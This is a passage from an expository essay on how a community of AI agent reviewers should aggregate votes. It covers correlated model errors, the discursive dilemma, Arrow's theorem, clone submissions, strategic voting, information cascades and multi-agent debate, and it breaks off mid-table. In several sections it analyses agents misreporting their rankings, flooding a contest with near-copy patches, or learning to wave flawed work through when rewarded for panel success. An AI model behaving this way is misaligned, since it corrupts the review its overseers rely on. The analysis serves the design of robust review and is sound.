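Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two voters, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the formula for experts who each estimate a quantity. It is based on the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if the experts repeated the exercise. If their errors are independent, averaging *n* estimates divides the variance by *n*. If their errors are correlated, they cancel less, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. So the average of 100 agents with a correlation of 0.2 has the same variance as the average of 4.8 independent agents, and adding more agents at that correlation never raises the equivalent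 number to five.

The correlation used in the formula must be between errors. The average correlation of 0.48 between the AI reviewers' scores at Agents4Science can't be used, because scores will also be correlated when reviewers all recognise good papers.

Even with the right correlation, a community can't tell from the effective number how often its majority will be right. For example, two communities might both have reviewers who are right 70% of the time on average and who vote independently on any given contribution.

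- In community A, half the contributions are easy and reviewers judge them correctly 85% of the time. They judge the other half correctly 55% of the time.
- In community B, reviewers judge 80% of the contributions correctly 77.5% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and reviewers judge them correctly only 40% of the time.

The correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0.107 in both communities, so panels of the same size have the same effective number of voters, but majority votes behave very differently in the two communities.

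| Reviewers | Majority right in A | Majority right in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| 15 | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| 101 | 92.2% | 80.4% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

In community A, correlation only increases the number of reviewers needed. Reviewers are better than chance even on the hard contributions, so the majority gets those right too if there are enough reviewers. In community B, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong about the misleading contributions. Accuracy is highest with 15 reviewers and then falls, because extra reviewers help little with ordinary work and make errors on misleading work more likely. Aksu states that a shared cause of error keeps the error rate above a fixed minimum, however many reviewers are added, if and only if it can make the committee less accurate than chance.

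Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. Community B shows one way this can happen. Its reviewers are independent only once the type of contribution is fixed, and they aren't competent on the misleading type. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim fails in community B beyond 15 reviewers, so a community needs evidence on how often its reviewers all find the same bad work convincing.

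### How strongly models' errors are correlated

The most direct evidence comes from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), in which 28 language models approved or rejected items whose validity was already known. Twenty were models with public weights and 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The other eight, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were used through an online service.

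| Task | Items | What made an item invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 400 | The evidence contradicted the claim |
| Mathematics | 400 | The solution contained one planted arithmetic error |
| Code review | 357 | A small change made the program fail a test |
| Truthfulness | 400 | The answer was a plausible misconception |

Each model voted on every item four times, once with randomness minimised and three times with some randomness, for 174,384 votes in total.

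Li and Hai describe the votes with a model in which every reviewer gives each item a hidden score. Part of the score is common to all reviewers and part is the reviewer's own:

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

*W* is the shared part, ε*ᵢ* is the individual part, and both follow a standard bell curve. The reviewer approves if the score falls below a cutoff, and the cutoff determines how often the reviewer approves valid or invalid work. ρ (rho) is the correlation between two reviewers' hidden scores. It is higher than the correlation between their votes, because a yes-or-no vote records only which side of the cutoff the score fell on. For two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.37 between the votes.

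In this model any positive correlation leaves a permanent error. Since the shared part has no upper limit, there are always some items on which it pushes reviewers below chance, as in community B. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, above one half, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

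Li and Hai found an average correlation ρ of about 0.6 between models with public weights from different families. At that level, if each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of an infinitely large panel would be wrong 13.9% of the time. The correlations varied a lot between pairs of models. With the highest and lowest 5% of correlations excluded, the majority's error rate would range from 4% to 18%.

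Asking the same model again barely helped. The median correlation between repeated votes by one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the average loss by only 0.001. When five models could reason before voting on the fact-checking task, the correlation between each model's repeated votes on invalid items fell to 0.80, but the correlation between different models that reasoned was only 0.38 on the same task. A community that uses ten copies of one model as reviewers therefore gets little more information than it would from one copy, unless the copies have different evidence to work from.

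Larger panels of different models helped, though far less than Condorcet's formula predicts. If reviewers were independent and each was right 70% of the time, going from 3 to 25 would cut the error rate from 21.6% to 1.7%. Li and Hai drew 500 random panels and expanded each from 3 models to 25. The average loss, a measure that combines both kinds of error, fell by about 21% in fact checking, 13% in code review and 11% in truthfulness. In mathematics it rose slightly. Many of the small models did little better than guessing when they judged mathematical solutions, so adding them did not improve the panel.

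#### Setting a threshold with correlated reviewers

Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations helps a community choose a threshold. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations from half the items, chose the threshold that should minimise the loss, and measured the actual loss on the other half. They repeated this for values of κ from 0.25 to 4, with panels of three to nine voters.

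| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (×100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

Taking costs and individual error rates into account produced 82% of the improvement. Also accounting for correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only a little more. A community without enough data to estimate correlations can therefore still get most of the benefit. This may not hold when one cost is more than four times the other, because the experiment didn't cover such cases.

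Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of validity than a vote with one dissent. Suppose nine reviewers each approve valid work 75% of the time, independently, so all nine approve it only 7.5% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of invalid contributions fool every reviewer, while the rest get few votes. A unanimous vote then raises the odds that the work is valid by a factor of only 1.5. A vote of eight to one raises them by a factor of more than 8,000, because the invalid work that fools everyone never gets a dissenting vote. Real cases won't divide this neatly, but Li and Hai prove that the same reversal can happen in their model when errors are more correlated on invalid work than on valid work. They found this difference in correlation for some pairs of AI models, especially in fact checking and truthfulness.

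These estimates have weaknesses. Li and Hai had to leave out many pairs because a model that approves or rejects nearly everything gives too little variation to estimate a correlation. They also had to adjust 77% of the panels' correlation matrices to make them mathematically consistent. The items were short and had known answers, but a community also has to judge long papers whose flaws may include a missing comparison or an unjustified conclusion.

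#### A majority that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while the models' majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

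In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority did better than 11 of the 15 models and about ten percentage points better than the average model, at 74.6%. Their conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is therefore too strong. Voting would have helped a community that didn't know which model was best, but harmed one that did, much as equal votes wasted the judgment of the 90% accurate reviewer in the earlier example. The study didn't test a weighted vote, but log-odds weights would have given the best model, at 90.5% accuracy, more than twice the weight of the worst, at 57.7%.

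They also point out that at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, which they take as a sign of how much the group knew and failed to use. But if fifteen models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of unused knowledge.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the questions. Of the ten hardest, two required a document that the models hadn't received, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one contained an error. Adding more reviewers who lacked the same information wouldn't have fixed any of these mistakes, though providing the document might have fixed the first two.

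#### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied many more models, though older ones. It compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

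Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but the differences were modest. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture each added about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies had made them, so a community may not escape correlated errors by waiting for better models. Part of this effect may come from the tests, because the questions that strong models still get wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

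Li and Hai found no clear effect of family. After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, they found that pairs from the same family had a correlation 0.06 lower than other pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.20 lower to 0.06 higher. This contradicts the previous result less than it seems to, because several of their same-family pairs joined a very small model with a much larger one, and their data are consistent with a modest family effect in either direction. Still, the fact that two reviewers come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

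Correlation between a reviewer's mistakes and the author's also matters. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. A panel of reviewers that all run on the author's model may therefore accept the author's mistakes unanimously.

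### Choosing a panel that helps

A panel can still be useful, but its members have to be both accurate and independent. Suppose a community's best reviewer is right 85% of the time and two more reviewers join it, all with equal votes. If the two are exact copies of the first, the majority is still right 85% of the time. If they are independent and each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 88.1% of the time, even though each is less accurate than a copy would be. If they are independent but each right only 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 76.8%.

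*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. For correlated models, it proposes starting with the most informative model and then repeatedly adding whichever one adds the most information about the right answer, given the votes the panel already has. This balances accuracy with diversity, because a strong model that repeats the others' votes adds little, and so does an unusual model that is often wrong.

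Turkmen and colleagues tested their method for choosing panels with 12 models on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. Choosing the most accurate models produced a panel made up mostly of OpenAI models, whose errors were highly correlated (about 0.7 to 0.8 on the hidden scale, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies). Their method picked two OpenAI models, then Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though more accurate OpenAI models were still available. Its five-member panels were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

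A method that rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity between votes did worse, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. By its third pick, it had chosen GPT-4.1-nano, the second-weakest of the 12 models. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* describes a similar trade-off for numerical forecasts. In a large group, a member can make up for lower accuracy by differing from the others, and the rate at which difference offsets accuracy is constant.

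Choosing the models carefully reduced errors only slightly. In one run, GPT-5-chat, the best single model, was wrong about 16.9% of the time. Five carefully chosen models improved on that by roughly half a percentage point but needed five times as many queries, and the five most accurate models didn't improve on it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a chosen panel of six was wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and about 15.0% for the best single model. Whether the improvement justifies the extra queries depends on how serious a mistake would be.

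Turkmen and colleagues combined the votes by looking up which answer was usually right when the same pattern of votes occurred before, rather than by simple majority. This method can use regularities that a majority vote would miss, but it needs a lot of data. Twelve voters can produce 4,096 patterns, many of them rare, which helps explain why using all 12 models gave worse results than using five.

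Any such method requires contributions whose validity the community already knows. The community can use them to find out how often each reviewer accepts invalid work and rejects valid work, and which reviewers catch errors that the best reviewer misses. It could create these test cases by planting errors in sound contributions, as Li and Hai did with arithmetic and code. But real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a reviewer that catches a changed number may not notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence.

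## What goes wrong when the vote covers several claims or several candidates?

A simple majority works well for one question with two answers. But a paper usually makes several claims that depend on one another, and honest reviewers can reach majority verdicts on those claims that contradict each other. A community also sometimes has to choose among rivals, such as four patches for the same bug, and the winner can change when somebody withdraws a candidate that had no chance of winning.

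### Verdicts that contradict each other

Suppose a community counts a paper as valid only if its code runs correctly and its data support its claim. Three reviewers disagree:

| | Code correct? | Data support the claim? | Paper valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel contradicts itself even though each reviewer is consistent. It finds by two votes to one that the paper meets each of the two conditions, but also by two votes to one that the paper isn't valid. Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call it the *discursive dilemma*.

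If the paper must also meet a third condition, that it is new, and each reviewer thinks it fails a different one of the three, every condition passes by two votes to one even though all three reviewers reject the paper.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They considered panels of two or more that vote on at least two separate claims, on whether both are true, and on the negations of these statements. They asked for a voting rule that meets the following conditions:

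- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of verdicts that consistent reviewers could give.
- **Anonymity:** it treats all reviewers alike.
- **Systematicity:** the decision on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and the standard is the same for every statement.
- **Collective rationality:** the panel accepts every statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

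No rule meets all of them, as the three reviewers above show. "The code is correct", "the data support the claim" and "the paper is not valid" have two votes each, so anonymity and systematicity require the panel to treat the three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has to accept that the code is wrong, the data don't support the claim and the paper is valid, which is also a contradiction. The argument extends to any larger odd panel by adding pairs of reviewers, one who accepts the first two statements and one who rejects both, because each pair adds one vote to each of the three statements. A panel with an even number of reviewers can split equally over whether the paper is valid, and the rule then has to accept both "valid" and "not valid" or reject both.

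Giving more weight to the votes of agents with good records doesn't avoid the dilemma, unless one agent gets all the power. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes a later result by Pauly and van Hees, which shows that if a community drops anonymity but keeps the other conditions, the only rules left are those in which one reviewer decides everything.

### Voting on the conditions or on the paper

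A panel can vote on each condition and work out from the results whether the paper is valid. This *premise-based* procedure accepts the paper in the example, but it gives up systematicity because it ignores the reviewers' opinions on whether the paper is valid. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, the panel votes only on the paper as a whole, and in the example it rejects the paper. The panel then has no verdict on the code or the data, so the author doesn't know what to fix, and another agent doesn't know whether the dataset is safe to use.

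Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, worked out how often each procedure gets the right answer. Suppose papers meet each condition half the time, independently, so a quarter of them are valid. Five reviewers judge each condition correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Their formulas then give these figures:

| What the panel votes on | Valid papers accepted | Invalid papers accepted | All papers judged correctly |
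|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition | 70.0% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| The paper as a whole | 48.1% | 4.6% | 83.6% |

The vote on the whole paper is stricter because a reviewer has to approve both conditions before voting in favour. For a valid paper, that happens only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Voting on each condition is better if false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, but voting on the whole paper is better once a false acceptance does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false rejection.

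Bovens and Rabinowicz found that conclusion-based voting tends to do better when the panel is small, the reviewers are less accurate and few papers meet the conditions. In those cases, it benefits from lucky mistakes, as when a reviewer misses a paper's real fault but objects to a sound part, and so still votes correctly to reject it. If papers meet each condition only 20% of the time, the five reviewers are right about 95.4% of papers when they vote on each paper as a whole and 92.7% when they vote on each condition. This is a poor argument for conclusion-based voting, because only 4% of those papers are valid and rejecting every paper would be right 96% of the time.

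If the panel must also be right for the right reasons, premise-based voting is always better under these assumptions. In the example, the chance that the panel judges both conditions correctly is 70.0%, while the chance that more than half of the reviewers each judge both correctly is only 48.1%. This matters when agents reuse one another's code and data, because an agent may want only one part of a paper.

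The difference grows with the size of the panel. With 101 such reviewers, premise-based voting accepts nearly every valid paper, while conclusion-based voting accepts only about 42% of them, and adding more reviewers lowers that figure. Under conclusion-based voting, a larger panel helps valid papers only if reviewers are right more than 70.7% of the time (the square root of one half). If a paper has to meet five conditions, that threshold rises to 87.1% on each. A community that gives reviewers a long checklist and then asks for a single yes or no may therefore reject most of its valid work, even if the reviewers are good.

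These figures are too optimistic for AI reviewers, whose errors are often correlated. If most of the panel misses the same bug in the code, a separate vote on the code won't reveal it. But premise-based voting at least lets the community settle each condition by a method suited to that condition, such as running the code.

### A fixed order or a higher threshold

A community could also take the questions in a fixed order and vote only on those that earlier decisions haven't settled. The verdicts are then always consistent, but they depend on the order. In the example, a panel that starts with the code and the data accepts both, so it has to accept the paper. A panel that starts with the paper rejects it. If it takes the code next, it accepts the code and has to find that the data don't support the claim, although two of the three reviewers think they do. If it takes the data next instead,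 it has to find the code faulty. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which part of the paper the panel rejects.

Another way out is to require more votes. List gives a threshold that always prevents contradictions. It depends on *k*, the size of the largest set of statements that cannot all be true, although they could be if any one of them were dropped. The panel is consistent if each statement needs more than this share of the votes:

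$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

In the example, *k* is 3, and the three statements are that the code is correct, that the data support the claim, and that the paper is not valid. If more than two-thirds of the reviewers accepted each statement, fewer than a third would reject each one, so at least one reviewer would have to accept all three, which a consistent reviewer can't do. With five conditions instead of two, *k* is 6 and the threshold rises to more than five-sixths.

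The drawback of a two-thirds threshold is that the panel often decides nothing. If seven of ten reviewers approve the code and seven approve the data, both pass. But only four reviewers may approve both, so the paper gets four votes for and six against, and neither side reaches two-thirds. The community can still accept the paper if it also accepts whatever follows from its earlier decisions, but this again gives up systematicity.

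The dilemma doesn't arise if the reviewers can be ordered from lenient to strict in the same way on every question. If reviewer C rejected both the code and the data, for example, A would be the most lenient and C the strictest, and the majority would always agree with B, in the middle. Since B's verdicts are consistent, the majority's would be too. Johnson cites the discursive dilemma as a reason to let agents exchange arguments before they vote. Discussion may produce such an ordering but doesn't guarantee it, so the community still needs a rule for when it doesn't. Premise-based voting seems the best default, because it gives a separate verdict on each part that other agents might use.

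### Choosing among rival contributions

When several contributions compete for the same place, each reviewer can rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, and we can treat the candidates as four patches for the same bug.

| Reviewers | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
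| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Three well-known rules choose three different patches.

- **Plurality** counts first places. A wins with 8, against 7 for B, 6 for C and none for D.
- **The Borda count** gives a patch three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. B wins with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D.
- **Pairwise majority** compares the patches two at a time. C wins, because it beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

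Plurality is the hardest rule to defend here, because A wins even though 13 of the 21 reviewers rank it last and it would lose to any other patch in a two-way vote. The choice between B and C is harder. C beats every rival, but B loses to C by only one vote and beats D by a much wider margin than C does.

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has a serious flaw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a way to turn individual rankings into a group ranking that meets five conditions:

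- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

If there are at least three options and two or more voters, no rule meets all five.

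Majority votes between pairs of candidates can produce a cycle. If three reviewers rank three patches A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every patch loses to another. List shows that this is another case of the discursive dilemma, since "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" each have a majority but can't all be true.

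The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the seven reviewers in the third row move D below C. C gains seven points and now beats B by 45 to 44, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. Plurality violates the same condition. If the five reviewers in the second row move C ahead of A, A falls from 8 first places to 3 and drops behind B, although every reviewer still ranks A and B in the same order as before. Plurality can also tie two patches when every reviewer prefers one to the other, if neither has any first places.

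Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so a community can avoid it by asking reviewers to score each contribution separately. If the scores don't depend on what else is in the contest, withdrawing one patch can't change the order of the others. But averaging the scores makes sense only if they mean the same thing to every reviewer. At Agents4Science, a 4 from Gemini was much weaker praise than a 4 from GPT-5.

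The theorem applies to honest estimates of quality as well as to conflicting wishes, since the proof uses only the rankings. But independence of irrelevant alternatives is less compelling when there is a true order to find. A reviewer who puts D between B and C may think that B is much better than C, and this could be evidence about their true order. In 1988, the economist H. Peyton Young studied voters who judge each pair of options correctly with the same probability, above one half, and make their errors independently. He showed that the group ranking most likely to be correct is the one that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. For the 21 reviewers, that ranking is C, B, D, A. But if the reviewers are only slightly better than chance, the single patch most likely to be best is the Borda winner, B. No rule is therefore best for every purpose, even for a panel that cares only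 about the truth.

### Near-copies of a submission

In the Borda count above, all 21 reviewers rank D below B. Yet withdrawing D changes the winner from B to C, by 24 points to 23. Anyone who wants B to win therefore has a reason to keep a worse patch in the contest, and the simplest way to make one is to copy B and make the copy slightly worse.

Suppose the contest starts with only A, B and C, and B's author submits B′, which every reviewer ranks just below B. B now gets an extra point from each of the 21 reviewers, while C gets one only from the 11 who prefer it to B. B goes from losing to C by 24 points to 23 to winning by 44 to 35, although no reviewer has changed their opinion of any patch.

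Under plurality voting, a near-copy of a candidate takes votes from the original. If A has eight supporters and B has seven, A wins. But if an agent submits a near-copy of A and half of A's supporters put the copy first, A and the copy get four first places each and B wins with seven. A's author is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a rival might.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman gave the standard definition of this problem in 1987. A group of options is a set of *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, if it doesn't, which option wins.

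| Rule | How it works | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places wins | No, clones split support |
| Borda count | Points for each place | No, clones can add points |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drop the option with the fewest first places and pass those votes on | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Accept pairwise results from the largest majority down, skipping any that would make a cycle | Yes |

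Tideman devised ranked pairs, and a later refinement made it independent of clones even when majorities tie. The 21 reviewers' majorities form no cycle, so C wins under ranked pairs, as the one patch that would beat each of the others. Instant runoff also resists clones, but it eliminates D and then C. C's six votes go to B, which then beats A by 13 to 8. For a community of agents, ranked pairs looks like the better choice, because software can easily count the votes.

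The type of ballot matters too. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* tests groups of agents that choose an answer by giving it one vote, ranking all the answers, sharing out up to 25 points, or listing every answer they approve of.<br>

Near-copies of a good answer would affect some of the ballots in this 2026 study more than others. An agent with one vote must choose between the answer and its copy, and an agent with 25 points must split them between the two, but an agent that lists the answers it approves can include both.

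Clones matter more among agents than among people because an agent can produce fifty reworded versions of a patch in minutes. Keeping fake accounts out of the electorate doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs no extra votes. When agents' own answers count as votes, copies can also arise by accident, because agents often make the same mistake. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) therefore merges redundant lines of reasoning and then examines where the remaining ones diverge.

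Independence of clones protects only against copies that every reviewer ranks next to the original, so the guarantee fails if even one reviewer puts another patch between them. Fifty copies also take up reviewers' time under any voting rule. Johnson's protocol therefore compares the text of each new submission with existing ones and rejects those that are too similar. An agent may get past such a filter by rewording its work more thoroughly, so a community that ranks rival submissions should use both a filter and a voting rule that resists clones.

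### Voting strategically to get a better result

All the problems so far can arise even when every reviewer votes honestly, whether the reviewers are looking for the truth or want different things. Those aims matter a great deal in *strategic voting*, where a reviewer casts a ballot that doesn't reflect their own view in order to get a better result.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Their theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, always choose a single winner and allow at least three of the options to win. The only such rules that never reward misreporting are those under which one voter always gets their way.

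In the Borda contest between A, B and C, for example, C leads B by 24 points to 23. One of the seven reviewers who rank the patches B-C-A could submit B-A-C instead, which takes a point from C and ties it with B. If the community breaks ties alphabetically, B then wins. In the contest with all four patches, B leads C by 44 to 38, and four of the five reviewers who rank them A-C-B-D can make C win by submitting C-A-D-B. Agents that run on the same model might find the same strategy without consulting one another.

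Strategic voting can be difficult even when the theorem applies. These reviewers needed to know roughly how the others would vote, so hiding the ballots until everyone has voted makes it harder. The theorem doesn't apply to a vote between two options. Under simple majority, a reviewer who wants a paper accepted can never help it by voting to reject it.

Splitting that decision into several questions brings the problem back. In the example with the code and the data, reviewer B thinks the code is correct but wants the community to reject the paper. Under premise-based voting, B can get the paper rejected by claiming that the code is wrong too, since the code then fails by two votes to one. List reports that a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if the decision on each statement depends solely on the votes on that statement, and an extra vote for a statement never causes its rejection.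 Premise-based voting fails the first requirement, because the votes on the code affect the decision on the paper.

Manipulation of this kind requires conflicting preferences. Reviewers' preferences may conflict if their operators submitted some of the patches, or if accepted work earns credit that a reviewer wants to deny a competitor. If all the reviewers want only the best patch to win and agree on how bad each mistake would be, none of them gains by defeating the others' aims.

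### Voting against one's own evidence

Reviewers who all want the right answer can still have a reason to vote against what they found. In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes honest voting, which isn't always rational. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a rational reviewer should ask what would have to be true for their vote to change it.

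Suppose five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, a contribution is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and accepting invalid work is as harmful as rejecting valid work. The community accepts work only if all five vote to accept it. A reviewer who has found an apparent flaw can therefore change the result only if the other four vote to accept. If those four vote honestly, the odds that the work is valid are about 30 to 1. The apparent flaw lowers the odds to about 13 to 1, so the reviewer should assume the finding was a mistake and vote to accept.

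But if everyone reasons like this, a vote to accept means very little. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out in 1998 where the reasoning leads. Let σ (sigma) be the probability that a reviewer who has found a flaw votes to accept anyway. Each reviewer then votes for valid work with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)σ and for invalid work with probability 1 − *p* + *p*σ. The situation is stable when a reviewer who has found a flaw has no reason to prefer either vote:

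$$\left(\frac{p+(1-p)\sigma}{1-p+p\sigma}\right)^{4}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}=1$$

With *p* at 70%, σ is about 0.58, so reviewers ignore the flaws they find more than half the time.

| Voting rule and behaviour | Valid work accepted | Invalid work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, honest | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Unanimity, honest | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic | 51.2% | 17.8% |

When reviewers vote strategically, a unanimity rule accepts more invalid work than a simple majority vote among honest reviewers would, even though a community would presumably adopt the rule to keep invalid work out. The rule also rejects nearly half of the valid work. As the panel grows, the share of invalid work it accepts rises towards 22.7%.

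AI reviewers might not behave this way. An agent told only to report what it found has no reason to work out when its vote would matter. But an agent trained or rewarded for the panel's success does, and it might learn to wave work through without making the calculation explicitly. The model also assumes that reviewers can't share their evidence before they vote.

Austen-Smith and Banks's analysis suggests, as a remedy, setting the threshold that makes the best use of honest votes. If false acceptance and false rejection are equally harmful and the work is initially as likely to be valid as invalid, that threshold is a simple majority. On a panel of five, a reviewer's vote then matters only when the other four split two to two, and the reviewer's own evidence should decide. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the best threshold is four votes out of five,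 and a vote matters when the others split three to one in favour. The reviewer's own finding then determines whether the odds are high enough to accept the work, so voting honestly is still best. Raising the threshold further as a precaution would give reviewers a reason to discount the flaws they find.

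## Should reviewers discuss the work before they vote?

The strategic reviewers on a unanimity panel let flaws pass because they can only guess what the others found. If they could share their findings first, they wouldn't have to guess. Discussion also gives a lone reviewer a chance to persuade the rest. In DeepMind's swarm, prover-rho had a test file that demonstrated the grader's flaw, but in a silent vote that file would have counted for only one vote in a hundred.

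Suppose a proof contains a subtle error that each of nine reviewers independently has a 10% chance of finding. There is a 61% chance that at least one reviewer finds it, but less than a 0.1% chance that at least five do, the majority needed to reject the proof. If a reviewer who finds the error can show it to the others before the vote, the chance of rejection rises to about 61%.

This works only because the error is hard to find but easy to check, as with a counterexample to a theorem or an input that crashes a patch. If a reviewer instead shares a feeling that a paper's argument is thin, the others may copy that verdict, but they have no specific error to check.

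### How two early mistakes can settle a vote

Suppose reviewers vote in turn and each sees the earlier votes. Before review, the contribution is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and each reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence. The contribution is actually invalid, but the first two reviewers miss the flaw and vote to accept it.

The third reviewer finds the flaw. After the two earlier votes, the odds that the work is valid were (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and this finding lowers them to 7/3, or about 2.3 to 1. The work still seems more likely to be valid than not, so the third reviewer votes to accept. The fourth can work out that the third would have accepted whatever it found, so it learns nothing from the third vote. It therefore starts from the same odds as the third reviewer and also accepts whatever it finds, as does everyone after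 it. With 100 reviewers, the work passes by 100 votes to none, although about 69 of the last 98 found the flaw.

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an *information cascade*. The order of voting alone makes the reviewers' votes agree, even though each reviewer is diligent, reasons well and has independent evidence.

If each reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, and reviewers follow it whenever the odds are even, the first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their votes cancel and the next two start over. A long line of reviewers therefore has a 9/(9 + 49), or 15.5%, chance of ending in a wrong cascade, where later reviewers copy an early mistake. A hundred reviewers who vote in public are right about 84.5% of the time, barely better than a majority of five who vote in secret (83.7%). A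 majority of 101 secret voters would almost never be wrong.

A cascade is also fragile, because it is based on only two pieces of evidence. If the third reviewer had described the flaw instead of posting only a verdict, the fourth could have checked it.

### A debate, round by round

Researchers have mostly studied discussion among language models in the form of *multi-agent debate*. A typical debate goes like this:

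1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Software shows each agent the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and asks it to reconsider.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.
4. Software counts the final answers.

Suppose three agents are reviewing a proof. In the first round, two accept it and the third rejects it because a lemma fails when *n* is 2. In the next round, the two who accepted it may try *n* = 2, see the problem and change their votes. Or the third agent may read two confident explanations of why the proof works and drop its objection. Both discussions end in a unanimous vote, so unanimity alone doesn't show which one happened.

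Debates also differ in how they end. Of the methods in the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 20.6% continue until all the agents agree on one answer, while 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. In a system called Auto-Arena, a committee of judges votes on a debate between other agents.

### Does debate beat a simple vote?

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a model the same questions and counted their answers with and without debate, to separate the effect of debate from the effect of having several agents. The questions came from seven sets, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine.

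| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
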